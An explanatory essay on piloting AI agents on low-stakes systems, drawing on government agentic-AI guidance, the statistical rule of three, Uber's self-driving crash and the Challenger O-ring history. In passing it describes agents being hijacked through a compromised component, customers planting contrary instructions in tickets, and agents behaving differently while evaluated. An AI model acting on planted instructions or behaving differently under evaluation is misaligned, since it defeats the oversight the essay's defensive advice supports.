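# Where organizations first deploy autonomous agents and how early low-stakes incidents shape safety culture

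## Autonomous agents, pilots and safety culture

An autonomous agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions over several steps, such as running code, changing records or sending messages. Suppose a company uses one to sort customer-support tickets. The agent reads each message, works out whether it concerns a password, a late delivery or a disputed bill, and passes it to the right team. The agent has to check the customer's account to tell whether a bill is disputed or just misread, so the company also lets it read customer records. Leaking one of those records could do much more harm than missorting a ticket, which wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

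Many organizations say they try agents first on work of this kind, where mistakes do little harm, and government guidance recommends this. It is much less clear how starting this way affects the organization. After months of smooth operation and the occasional harmless failure, people might learn how the agent goes wrong and where to watch it. They might equally stop watching, and the company may later be just as lax with critical systems.

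### Agents, access rights and controls

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the components of an agent. A language model interprets and plans, written instructions set out the agent's role, and a memory stores material from earlier interactions. Tools, which are pieces of software the model can call, connect the agent to other systems. In the support example, one tool fetches the next ticket, another moves it to a queue, and a third looks up an account.

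An agent's tools and their permissions determine its access rights, meaning what it can read, change or delete, whatever task the company gave it. If the account tool can edit addresses as well as show them, the ticket agent can edit addresses. The company can instruct the agent not to, but the model can misread the instruction, and a malicious customer can put a contrary one in a ticket. IMDA therefore prefers blocking the tool itself to instructing the model not to use it.

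How much an agent can do is separate from how long it runs without asking anyone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as something they can choose for any given set of tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can call only a calculator has a lot of autonomy and hardly any power. A powerful agent with many tools has little autonomy if it keeps stopping for feedback.

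An auto-approve setting lets an agent act without asking a person before each step, which increases its autonomy but doesn't change its access rights. IMDA describes a partial version in Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which by default reads files without asking. A user's approval to edit files lasts until the end of the session, but approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a later command looks suspicious.

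A control is anything that limits or checks an agent. Before the ticket agent goes live, the company can make the account tool read-only, hide payment details and try the agent on invented customers in a test environment. While the agent works, a person can approve any reply before it leaves the company, and software can cut the agent off if it opens two hundred accounts in a minute. Afterwards, staff can read the logs and restore anything the agent damaged from backups.

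A control can be in place and still fail to prevent harm. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical failure of almost exactly this agent. A company deploys it to triage tickets and retrieve account information, adds another vendor's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent keeps relying on its initial permission, the attacker can reach account functions that should need a fresh check for every request. Weak separation between agents then lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds. All of this can happen even if every ticket goes to the right team. The blast radius, which is security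 engineers' term for how much one wrong action can damage, includes the company's money in this scenario.

### Pilots and the "non-critical" label

A pilot is a first, limited deployment that should show whether wider use makes sense. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners see gradual deployment as a way to limit risk until operators and users understand what the agent cannot do. They want any later change in the agent's access, whether an increase or a reduction, to depend on continuing evaluation, so a pilot fails its purpose if expansion is the only possible outcome.

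GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began a pilot with two coding agents in October 2025. According to IMDA, GovTech limited the first phase to its own employees, to systems that were not critical infrastructure, and to the agents' built-in abilities, with no link to outside tool servers, while it built central logging. The second phase, which was just beginning when IMDA published its account in mid-2026, adds developers in other agencies and later outside contractors. The first phase also showed that constant approval requests heavily burdened the people answering them, so GovTech let agents run some commands without approval inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. Whether this was a good replacement for human approval depends on how well the sandbox contains the agents.

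Pilots usually belong on a non-critical system, one whose failure its owner expects to be minor, contained and reversible. The owner can be wrong, partly because calling a system non-critical combines several judgments. The five judgments below follow factors that IMDA lists as affecting how much harm an agent could do.

| Part of the judgment | What the owner has to ask | The ticket agent |
|---|---|---|
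| Consequence of the task | How bad is it if the agent does the job wrong? | Minor: someone forwards the ticket |
| Sensitivity of the data | What could the agent expose? | Serious: names, addresses, payment history |
| Power to change things | Can it write, or only read? | Minor if the account tool is read-only |
| Reversibility | Can someone undo the action? | Easy for a misplaced ticket, impossible for a disclosed record |
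| Connection to other systems | What can it reach, and what can reach it? | Strangers write the tickets, and billing may be next door |

The worst answer in the table is a better guide to how critical this agent is than the average, because a single weakness is enough for an attack or an accident. An owner who looks only at the task will call the agent non-critical, but even a task as minor as posting a screenshot can expose sensitive data. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 images in public code repositories, some of them showing customer records and unreleased features.

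A careful organization can also give the same agent different levels of autonomy for different tasks. According to IMDA, before the automation company Dayos replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent, it scored every type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets were low in severity and fully reversible, and the agent handles these without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer signs off. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

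Dayos has put far more thought into this than a bare label involves, but it places "access requests" in the automated tier and "permission modifications" in the forbidden one, and the two must be similar. An administrator can revoke access in seconds, but that doesn't undo what someone has already read. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated tickets every two weeks, so a wrongful grant could last two weeks, or longer if the sample misses it.

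### Safety culture

Rules and settings have limited effect, since people decide every day whether to read the logs or mention an odd result. Safety culture here means the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organization treats risk when no rule or manager requires a particular response. The term has no agreed definition, and *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, collects several, including "the way we do things around here".

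An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its report on the Chernobyl accident. In IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group added that sound procedures are not enough "if merely practised mechanically", and it expected everyone in the nuclear industry to reply that they already did all this.

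Uber's self-driving test program had a safety culture that fell well short of its written policy. The program banned phone use at the wheel, taught the ban in the first week of training and made a breach punishable by dismissal. Each car had a camera facing the operator. After a fatal crash in 2018, Uber told investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that it checked the videos infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using phones. It dismissed nine and sent the other nine for retraining, although its policy called for dismissal.

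More rules do not necessarily close such a gap. The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein (2014) describes hospitals where persuasion and rules had failed to get doctors to wash their hands often enough. Eventually someone sincerely asked the doctors why, and they talked about inconvenience and lost time. Nobody had learned of these obstacles until the doctors felt able to mention them. One result was the easy hand-washing dispensers now found all over hospitals. For the ticket agent, policy might require a supervisor to read twenty of its decisions a day, but safety culture affects whether the supervisor still does so on a bad day and whether a colleague who skipped the review would admit it.

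### Low-stakes incidents, near misses and serious accidents

A low-stakes incident is a failure whose harm is real but small or recoverable. For example, one of Uber's test cars, while driving itself, struck a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode in the roughly 18 months before the program's fatal crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car.

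A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a safeguard held. CreditNirvana, an Indian company, sells a debt-collection platform that runs AI agents in a call center. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) reports that a security researcher found a key in a web page's code that opened 315,000 call recordings, and a broken login check that exposed 6.6 million accounts, some containing identity cards and full credit reports. The company fixed both flaws on June 2, 2026, the day it learned of them. One flaw could also have let an attacker manage the agents and run collection campaigns, according to Bureau of AI's *AI debt collection platform CreditNirvana exposed 6.6 million accounts*.

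This counts as a near miss because no one has reported any other use of the flaws. But they may have existed for years, and the company did not answer questions from *WIRED*, so other use could have gone unreported. The flaws were also ordinary web bugs, and no agent made a mistake.

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture".

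These categories sort events by outcome, which is an imperfect guide to danger. In another of the 37 earlier events, an Uber operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, so the event was both a low-stakes incident and a near miss. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* similarly distinguishes AI incidents, which cause actual harm, from AI hazards, which are potential dangers. Hazards are the wider category because they include circumstances in which nothing has happened yet.

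Near misses also go unreported more easily than serious accidents. Investigators will look into a pedestrian's death whether or not the company wants them to, but the public knows about CreditNirvana because an outsider found the flaws and wrote them up. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as a separate design question.

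### Four links

The worry about cheap beginnings is really a sequence of four claims:

1. Organizations start agents on minor systems.
2. People check the agents less as trouble-free use builds up.
3. Harmless failures do not correct this.
4. The loose controls reach important systems.

Any step in this sequence can fail to occur independently of the others, and a missing step does not always make an organization safer. An organization that gives an agent access to its production database in the first week skips the low-stakes stage and faces the danger without any drift in its habits.

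IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system, especially one that has performed reliably. It suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal that has no consequence, would also affect these figures. But reviewers would rarely overrule an agent that is nearly always right, so a low override rate alone does not show whether they are checking less.

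Harmless failures could also lead a company to restrict its agents, or they could change nothing. If the ticket agent sends one customer's address to another, the company might cut the agent's access that afternoon, or it might only apologize to the customer.

Loose controls can reach important systems in two ways. The first is that someone copies the pilot's settings to a bigger job. Some companies try to prevent this. The drug company MSD, in IMDA's account, puts agents with more autonomy through heavier review and is building an automatic policy check that must be in place before it enables the higher levels of autonomy. The second is that a minor system becomes important without being redeployed. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company reviews a procurement agent's permissions only at the initial deployment, and over time other agents come to rely on its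 output and trust its actions. Much more then depends on those permissions, although they haven't changed.

The whole sequence is harder to establish than any one part of it. If, hypothetically, each of the four links held independently in 70% of organizations, all four would hold in about a quarter of them (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Independence is doubtful, though, because a team that has stopped reading its logs will probably dismiss a small failure too. No known study follows the same organizations from first pilot to critical use, so the full sequence is an inference.

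There are three competing views of what to expect. The first is that organizations should start where mistakes do little harm, so that they can learn from live use how an agent fails. The second is that tolerating small failures lowers the standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies it to AI, although *Deviant Machines* (2026) considers it still a hypothesis for recent AI incidents. The third is that agents are, in the Australian Signals Directorate's phrase, "fundamentally IT systems", and that the damage they do depends more on what they can reach and who is monitoring them than on safety culture.

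## The case for starting where mistakes are cheap

People who favor starting on minor systems argue that nobody can foresee every way an agent will fail, so an organization should have its first failures where they will do little harm. The best-known official version of this advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the six-agency guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on May 1.

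### What the six agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter than most companies. They write that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For dull, repetitive work, they also suggest checking whether the organization needs to do it at all. Dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than handing it to an agent.

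The agencies doubt that current tests are good enough for an organization to rely on them and then deploy an agent wherever it is most valuable. Small changes in wording can alter the results, the tests capture only part of real working conditions, and an agent may behave differently while someone is evaluating it. IMDA also recommends gradual rollout on the grounds that developers can't test every outcome beforehand. It adds that a more realistic test carries its own risk, because the agent may need tools that affect the real world before anyone knows whether it can handle them. Live use on a minor system is a compromise that exposes the agent to real users and messy working conditions while limiting the damage its mistakes can do.

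IMDA says an organization can keep a first rollout small by limiting who uses the agent, which tools it has, or which systems it touches, for instance by starting with "lower-risk internal systems". The company with the ticket agent could begin with its own IT help desk, let only experienced staff use the agent, and withhold the tool that opens customer accounts.

In their chapter on deployment, the agencies set conditions for expanding an agent's role. Before launch, they want an organization to work out how an attacker might use the agent, decide who owns the risk, and rehearse its response to a compromised agent. Once running, the agent should stop and hand over to a person when unsure, and it should be unable to alter its own logs. The organization can then expand or reduce the agent's access and autonomy based on continuing evaluation, as long as people still oversee the agent and understand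 what it is doing.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that reviewers give priority to high-risk incidents, including cases where software blocked the agent or a person refused to approve an action. These cases do no harm, so a company that records only damage would miss them. But if the ticket agent tried to open a billing record and a filter stopped it, the attempt helps show what the agent would do without the filter.

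The guidance doesn't specify how many tasks or months of good performance justify wider access. It is also unclear how much access and autonomy the agencies think an agent should eventually have. They recommend "progressively increasing access and autonomy", but they also restrict agents to low-risk tasks and want organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency gains until security practices, standards and evaluation methods mature. A company that moved its agent from support tickets to payroll after a good pilot would be increasing access in steps, as recommended, but going beyond the low-risk tasks the agencies advise. The most consistent reading is that an agent can earn more freedom within low-risk work, but a good pilot does not by itself qualify it for anything critical.

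Survey evidence for the approach is thin. Deloitte (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise*. It found that the companies having the most success with agents start with lower-risk uses, build up their governance and expand deliberately. But success here means business success, not safety, and the leaders were describing their own companies. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to start small and to do well, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether starting small contributed to their success.

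Two other results from Deloitte show how demanding this approach is for companies. Nearly three-quarters of respondents planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% of those said they had a mature model for governing them. Only a quarter of respondents had moved 40% or more of their AI pilots into production, but 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. The pilot figures cover all kinds of AI, but if agent pilots move equally fast, companies will have little time to learn from one stage before the next begins.

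### Learning from small losses

The argument for starting where mistakes do little damage is older than AI agents. Sitkin (1992), in *Learning Through Failure*, argued for what he called a strategy of small losses, on the grounds that organizations learn more from modest failures than from success. Success gives people little reason to investigate because it confirms what they already believed, while a failure shows that some belief was wrong. If the failure is small, people can study it without also having to handle a disaster. The management scholar Rita McGrath goes further and writes that failures are about the only way an organization can meaningfully reset its expectations.

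Sitkin did not think that every failure is useful. In McGrath's summary, an instructive failure meets five conditions:

- It comes from a carefully planned action, so that people can tell why it went wrong.
- Its outcome was genuinely uncertain, so that people could not have known the answer in advance.
- It is modest in scale, so that it does not become a catastrophe.
- People deal with it quickly, so that little time passes between the outcome and their interpretation of it.
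- It happens in a setting familiar enough for people to draw a real lesson, as Psych Safety words the last condition in its summary of a later paper by Cannon and Edmondson.

These conditions are demanding for a mistake as ordinary as a misplaced ticket. Suppose the agent sends a disputed bill to the delivery team. If the company wrote down beforehand how well it expected the agent to do on each kind of ticket, and kept the model and instructions fixed, it has a decent chance of finding the cause. If someone switched models and rewrote two instructions that same week, the company may never find out which change was responsible. The cause is also harder to find if the investigation starts with a customer's complaint six weeks later.

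The condition about uncertainty excludes careless mistakes. If the company gives the agent permission to delete accounts, which it does not need for sorting tickets, and the agent deletes one, the company has learned something it could have learned without the incident.

Amy Edmondson, who wrote about Sitkin's "intelligent failures" in Harvard Business Review in 2011, also argues that most hospital accidents come from a series of small, unnoticed failures that happened to line up. Catching any one of them early could prevent the accident. The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance* makes a similar point about organizations in general, and adds that attention to small problems matters most where tasks are interconnected. It also accepts that deliberate experiments will produce more failures. By that reasoning, a pilot with thirty reported mistakes may have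 gone better than one with none.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that Madsen and Desai studied the orbital launch industry and concluded that organizations can learn more from failures than from successes, but a failed launch is rarely a small loss. Research on individuals has produced sharply conflicting results. Carnegie Mellon, describing work by its researcher Sunkee Lee, suggests that failure probably triggers some processes that help learning and others that hinder it, and that conditions determine which have the stronger effect.

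Sitkin's conditions also conflict when a company applies them to agents. The easiest way to keep losses modest is to take away the account tool, but the failures that most need study involve customer accounts. The more harmless a company makes a pilot, the harder it is to keep the pilot similar enough to the eventual job for its lessons to carry over.

### What a quiet pilot proves

Many pilots produce no visible failure, which leaves the company with only a count of tasks that went well. If the ticket agent had the same chance *p* of getting each ticket wrong, independently of the others, its chance of sorting 300 tickets without a mistake would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. An agent with a 1% failure rate would therefore still produce an error-free pilot about one time in twenty.

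Statisticians often use one in twenty as a cut-off and call the corresponding rate the 95% upper bound. For *n* tasks, the bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

This is the "rule of three", a general statistical rule. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, illustrates it with proofreading. After 20 pages without a typo, up to 15% of pages could still contain one, and after 200, up to 1.5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons who might think an operation is safe because no patient has come to harm so far. It takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

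| Pilot tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 later tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An agent that handles 300 tickets without a mistake could therefore still make 100 mistakes in the next 10,000. At 100 tickets a day, the company would finish that pilot in three days, but it would need 300 days to reach the 30,000 tickets in the last row of the table.

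The upper bound is a cautious limit, and a company shouldn't use it as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, warns that such caution can backfire when people put the bound into later predictions or decisions. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the pilot's results with what people believed beforehand. Those earlier beliefs matter a lot when the pilot has no failures to count. If the company starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, it should expect about 33 failures in the next 10,000 tickets. Another standard "neutral" starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 17. If the company has seen similar agents fail on 2% of tasks, and gives that experience the same weight as 100 tickets, it should expect 50. Winkler and colleagues would have the company openly use what it knows about similar agents.

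These figures are valid only if someone would have noticed any failure. If a supervisor checks only one ticket in ten, the perfect record covers 30 tickets and the bound is about 10%. If the supervisor reads all 300 but spots only half of the mistakes, the bound is about 2%.

The calculation also treats all failures alike, although some are much worse than others. If the agent discloses a customer's record on one ticket in 10,000, a pilot of 300 tickets has only a 3% chance of revealing this, while the chance of at least one disclosure over the following 10,000 tickets is about 63%. Small pilots are good at exposing frequent mistakes, but people argue for starting small largely because they fear rare, serious ones.

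### When the later work is different

These conclusions hold only if the later tasks resemble those in the pilot. If 270 of the 300 tickets concerned passwords and deliveries and 30 were disputed bills, the upper bound on the mistake rate for disputed bills alone is about 10%. If the company then gives the agent only disputed bills, the perfect pilot record is compatible with about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 tickets. If it later lets the agent pay refunds, the rule gives no bound for them, because the pilot included no refunds.

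The tasks may not be independent either. One model with one set of instructions handles every ticket, so an agent that misreads a certain bill layout will probably misread it each time. In an extreme case, if the 300 tickets come in 12 layouts and all tickets with the same layout succeed or fail together, the pilot amounts to 12 trials and the upper bound is about 22%.

Changes to the agent cause a similar problem. A new model, an extra tool or a rewritten instruction can produce failures that were impossible during the pilot, even if the tickets stay the same. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the May update recommends careful change management, because a small modification can have larger effects as a system becomes more complex. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want developers to evaluate agents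 under changes in tools, models and access. If the change is minor, a company can keep some confidence from the old version, but it needs an argument for doing so, because the 3/*n* rule doesn't justify it.

Attackers are the hardest case because they choose when to attack. They have little to gain from an internal help desk but much more from an agent that can pay refunds to strangers, and once they find a message that works, they can send it a thousand times. A record of handling friendly tickets, however long, doesn't put a limit on this risk. Deliberate attacks in testing are more informative. GovTech, the Singapore agency that first gave coding agents to its own staff, carried some out during its first phase, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026).

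### What the view must assume

A supporter of starting where mistakes do little harm can accept all of this arithmetic. On this view, a pilot is for finding out how an agent fails and building controls before the stakes rise, and a perfect score was never going to prove much. GovTech's experience fits this view. Rajah & Tann report that it used the first phase to set up its central logging, build a safe way of connecting approved outside tools, and fix early technical faults. These benefits would be worth having even if the agent never made a mistake.

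The benefit from failures is less certain, because it depends on people noticing them. Someone usually notices a misplaced ticket because the wrong team has to deal with it. If the agent opens a customer's record unnecessarily, the mistake may go unnoticed because it inconveniences nobody. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, that some tools act outside the monitored part of a system, and that logs can be so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract. IMDA suggests automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorized access or too many repeated tool calls. These would catch some failures, but they might well miss an unnecessary look at a record the agent has permission to open.

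Someone also has to investigate the mistake, which can be difficult. An agent can act differently when given the same request again, so staff may be unable to reproduce the mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also expect that mistakes will be hard to trace to one agent when several share a task. Edmondson warns in Harvard Business Review that people who expect to be blamed for a failure will not report it, and the organization then can't learn from it.

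Finally, the company has to decide on wider access after the investigation, so that the findings can affect the decision. The owner of the risk needs the authority to delay the next phase or remove permissions, and the willingness to use it even when the failure did almost no harm. If the company has already promised the billing team an agent by the first of the month, it may correct the instruction that misrouted a ticket and still give the agent the refund tool on schedule, without checking whether the same misreading could send money to the wrong customer.

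## The case that tolerated small failures lower the standard

If a company responds to the misrouted ticket by correcting one instruction and giving the agent the refund tool on schedule, it has also decided to tolerate similar failures. People who distrust low-stakes first deployments worry more about that decision than about the ticket, because whoever reviews the next failure can treat the decision as a precedent.

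Their best-documented case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a failed seal in one of the booster rockets. NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals, and Diane Vaughan developed her theory of normalization of deviance to explain why it kept launching. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes managers and engineers who repeatedly found evidence of danger, analyzed it and reclassified it as acceptable. Each decision looked unremarkable at the time, but together they led NASA to accept more and more risk.

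### The damage to the seals

A shuttle took off with a solid-fuel booster on each side. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters from steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup in case the primary ring failed. According to the Presidential Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was no damage.

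Engineers had doubts about the joint before the first launch. In a 1977 test, water pressure pushed a joint open by up to 0.052 inch, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1978 Ray wrote a memo, signed by his branch chief, warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". A year later they had received no answer and sent a second memo.

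Once the shuttle was flying, NASA recovered the boosters from the sea and inspectors took the joints apart. They looked for erosion, where gas had eaten into a ring, and for blow-by, where gas had got past a ring before it sealed. The findings concern the field joints, between segments, and the nozzle joints, at the bottom of each booster. These are the main entries in the Commission's record:

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
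|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inch of erosion on a primary ring in a field joint, the first in flight | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight and out of Marshall's problem-tracking system |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted that some erosion might happen on later flights |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Blow-by in both boosters, and the first sign of heat on a backup ring | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
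| 51-B, April 1985 | A nozzle joint whose primary ring had lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, with 0.032 inch gone from the backup | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle erosion, and blow-by in two field joints | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 61-C, January 12, 1986 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Launched *Challenger* 16 days later |

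### How the limit moved

In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision, Vaughan described a cycle in which NASA formally recognized a sign of danger, reviewed it, accepted the risk and launched again. Each review started from what the previous one had accepted.

After the February 1984 flight, the whole cycle took two months. Inspectors found a charred patch about an inch long on a primary ring. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall began tracking it. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed. Marshall recorded that no remedial action was necessary. On March 30, NASA's top-level review accepted the possibility of some erosion, and the next shuttle flew a week later. The limit had risen from zero to 0.090 inch, which was 0.005 inch less than the amount missing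 from the ring in the test.

Later hot-gas tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that this left a safety factor of about two and a half, because the worst erosion in any field joint had been 0.053 inch. That figure is reassuring only if the worst damage so far was close to the worst possible. Earlier reviews had compared the tolerable damage with the worst damage that Thiokol predicted, which left a margin of only about 5.5%.

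Erosion on the April 1985 flight reached 0.171 inch, nearly twice the predicted maximum. Thiokol had assumed that the primary ring would seal, and this one never did. Mulloy and his colleagues blamed the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the rings before launch. At 100 pounds per square inch (psi), the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas could hide a bad seal, so they raised the pressure to 200 psi. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the one for the field joint too.

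NASA and Thiokol knew that raising the pressure made damage to the rings more likely. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could then shoot through the holes onto the rings. As the pressure in the nozzle check rose from 50 to 100 to 200 psi, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. Both organizations accepted the extra erosion in order to know that each ring was in place. Vaughan explains that erosion had by then become a "routine signal". Engineers expected it, so finding it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

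Vaughan also describes mixed and weak signals. A mixed signal is bad news followed by good news, as when two flights in late 1984 came back with no O-ring damage after three consecutive flights with damage. A weak signal is one that people can attribute to unusual circumstances. The January 1985 flight, for example, had the worst blow-by so far, after three nights on the launch pad at around 20°F. Engineers suspected the cold, but they thought Florida was unlikely to have such a cold spell again.

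Thiokol tested how cold affected the rings that spring. At 100°F, a squeezed ring kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F at launch.

The flight record also linked damage to temperature, but only if people included the undamaged flights. On the night before the launch, the managers compared only the damaged flights, whose temperatures ran from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. According to the Commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. These figures appear to count only field joints. Of the 23 flights with recovered boosters, seven had damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among those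 seven is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission looked for a pattern after the accident. Still, a company that records only its agent's failures would have the same difficulty working out their causes.

*Challenger*'s last launch was the shuttle program's 25th. The 24 safe returns before it were compatible, by the rule of three, with a loss rate as high as about one flight in eight.

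### Following the rules into an accident

People often use "normalization of deviance" to mean that staff ignore safety rules, get away with it and stop caring. Vaughan expected to find something like that at NASA. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she chose the agency because she wanted a case of organizational misconduct, but changed her mind after reading the documents in the National Archives.

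Diane Vaughan found that the Thiokol engineers who objected on the eve of the Challenger launch had for years recommended flying despite damage to the O-rings. Some other engineers favored the launch, but the Rogers Commission did not call them to testify. Vaughan concludes that conformity caused the disaster. NASA's rules required engineers to analyze every anomaly before the next flight and to support their recommendation with numbers, and they did so each time. They kept writing "acceptable risk" in the paperwork as the amount of damage it covered grew.

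NASA's official rating of the joint had a similar history. In 1980 NASA rated the joint as having a backup, although according to the same entry nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the joint had opened. In December 1982 Marshall changed the rating to show no backup, meaning that one leak could destroy the shuttle. NASA's safety requirements did not allow such a joint, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next flight. The new rating was more accurate, but several managers told the Commission they had continued to believe the second ring would work in nearly all cases.

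Vaughan goes too far when she writes that NASA managers followed every launch decision rule. The Commission found that Marshall should have reported the launch constraint it imposed in July 1985 to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of it. Because this rule belonged to the problem-reporting system, her statement about launch decisions may be literally true. It is safer to say that the engineers mostly followed the rules and the violations do not explain why they found the damage acceptable. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarizes the Commission's harsher view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials.

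This distinction matters for a company with agents, because an auditor who checks only for broken rules could miss the whole process. If the policy for the ticket agent requires a supervisor to assess every failure and sign a statement that the risk is acceptable, the supervisor could follow it faithfully for a year while accepting larger and larger failures.

### Schedules and summaries

Vaughan gives two further reasons why nobody reversed the process, of which production pressure is the more familiar. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, which required frequent flights, and it declared the shuttle "operational" after only four flights. Vaughan argues that schedules mostly influenced people without anyone giving an order. As long as engineers had figures showing that the boosters were safe, they could not delay flights to find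 out why the rings were eroding, and concerns without figures to support them had little influence.

The conference call on the night before the launch shows how this affected the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait until the temperature reached 53°F, as on the coldest earlier flight, which had also had the worst damage. But their charts were inconsistent and included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F. Marshall's managers attacked the analysis, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. When Marshall asked whether anyone had more to say, none of the 34 participants at the three sites objected. Vaughan thinks that, in hindsight, engineers' hunches should have been enough to stop a launch, even though NASA was right to demand numbers for going ahead.

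In *System Effects*, Vaughan calls the other reason structural secrecy, which means that an organization's structure can keep the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is, even when nobody is hiding anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the erosion, but senior reviewers relied on the project team to tell them what it meant. On February 8, 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis so far of the damage, including the possible effect of cold. At the top-level review 13 days later, all that remained of this analysis was a single remark that the damage was acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy".

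Some engineers were much more alarmed than their official recommendations suggest. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. In October another Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, opened a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!" He told the Commission that he had come to think Thiokol should ship no more motors until the joint was fixed, but had not said so to the right people. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell said he drafted the request "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system marked the problem closed on January 23, which Mulloy called an error, and the launch constraint therefore did not come up in *Challenger*'s review.

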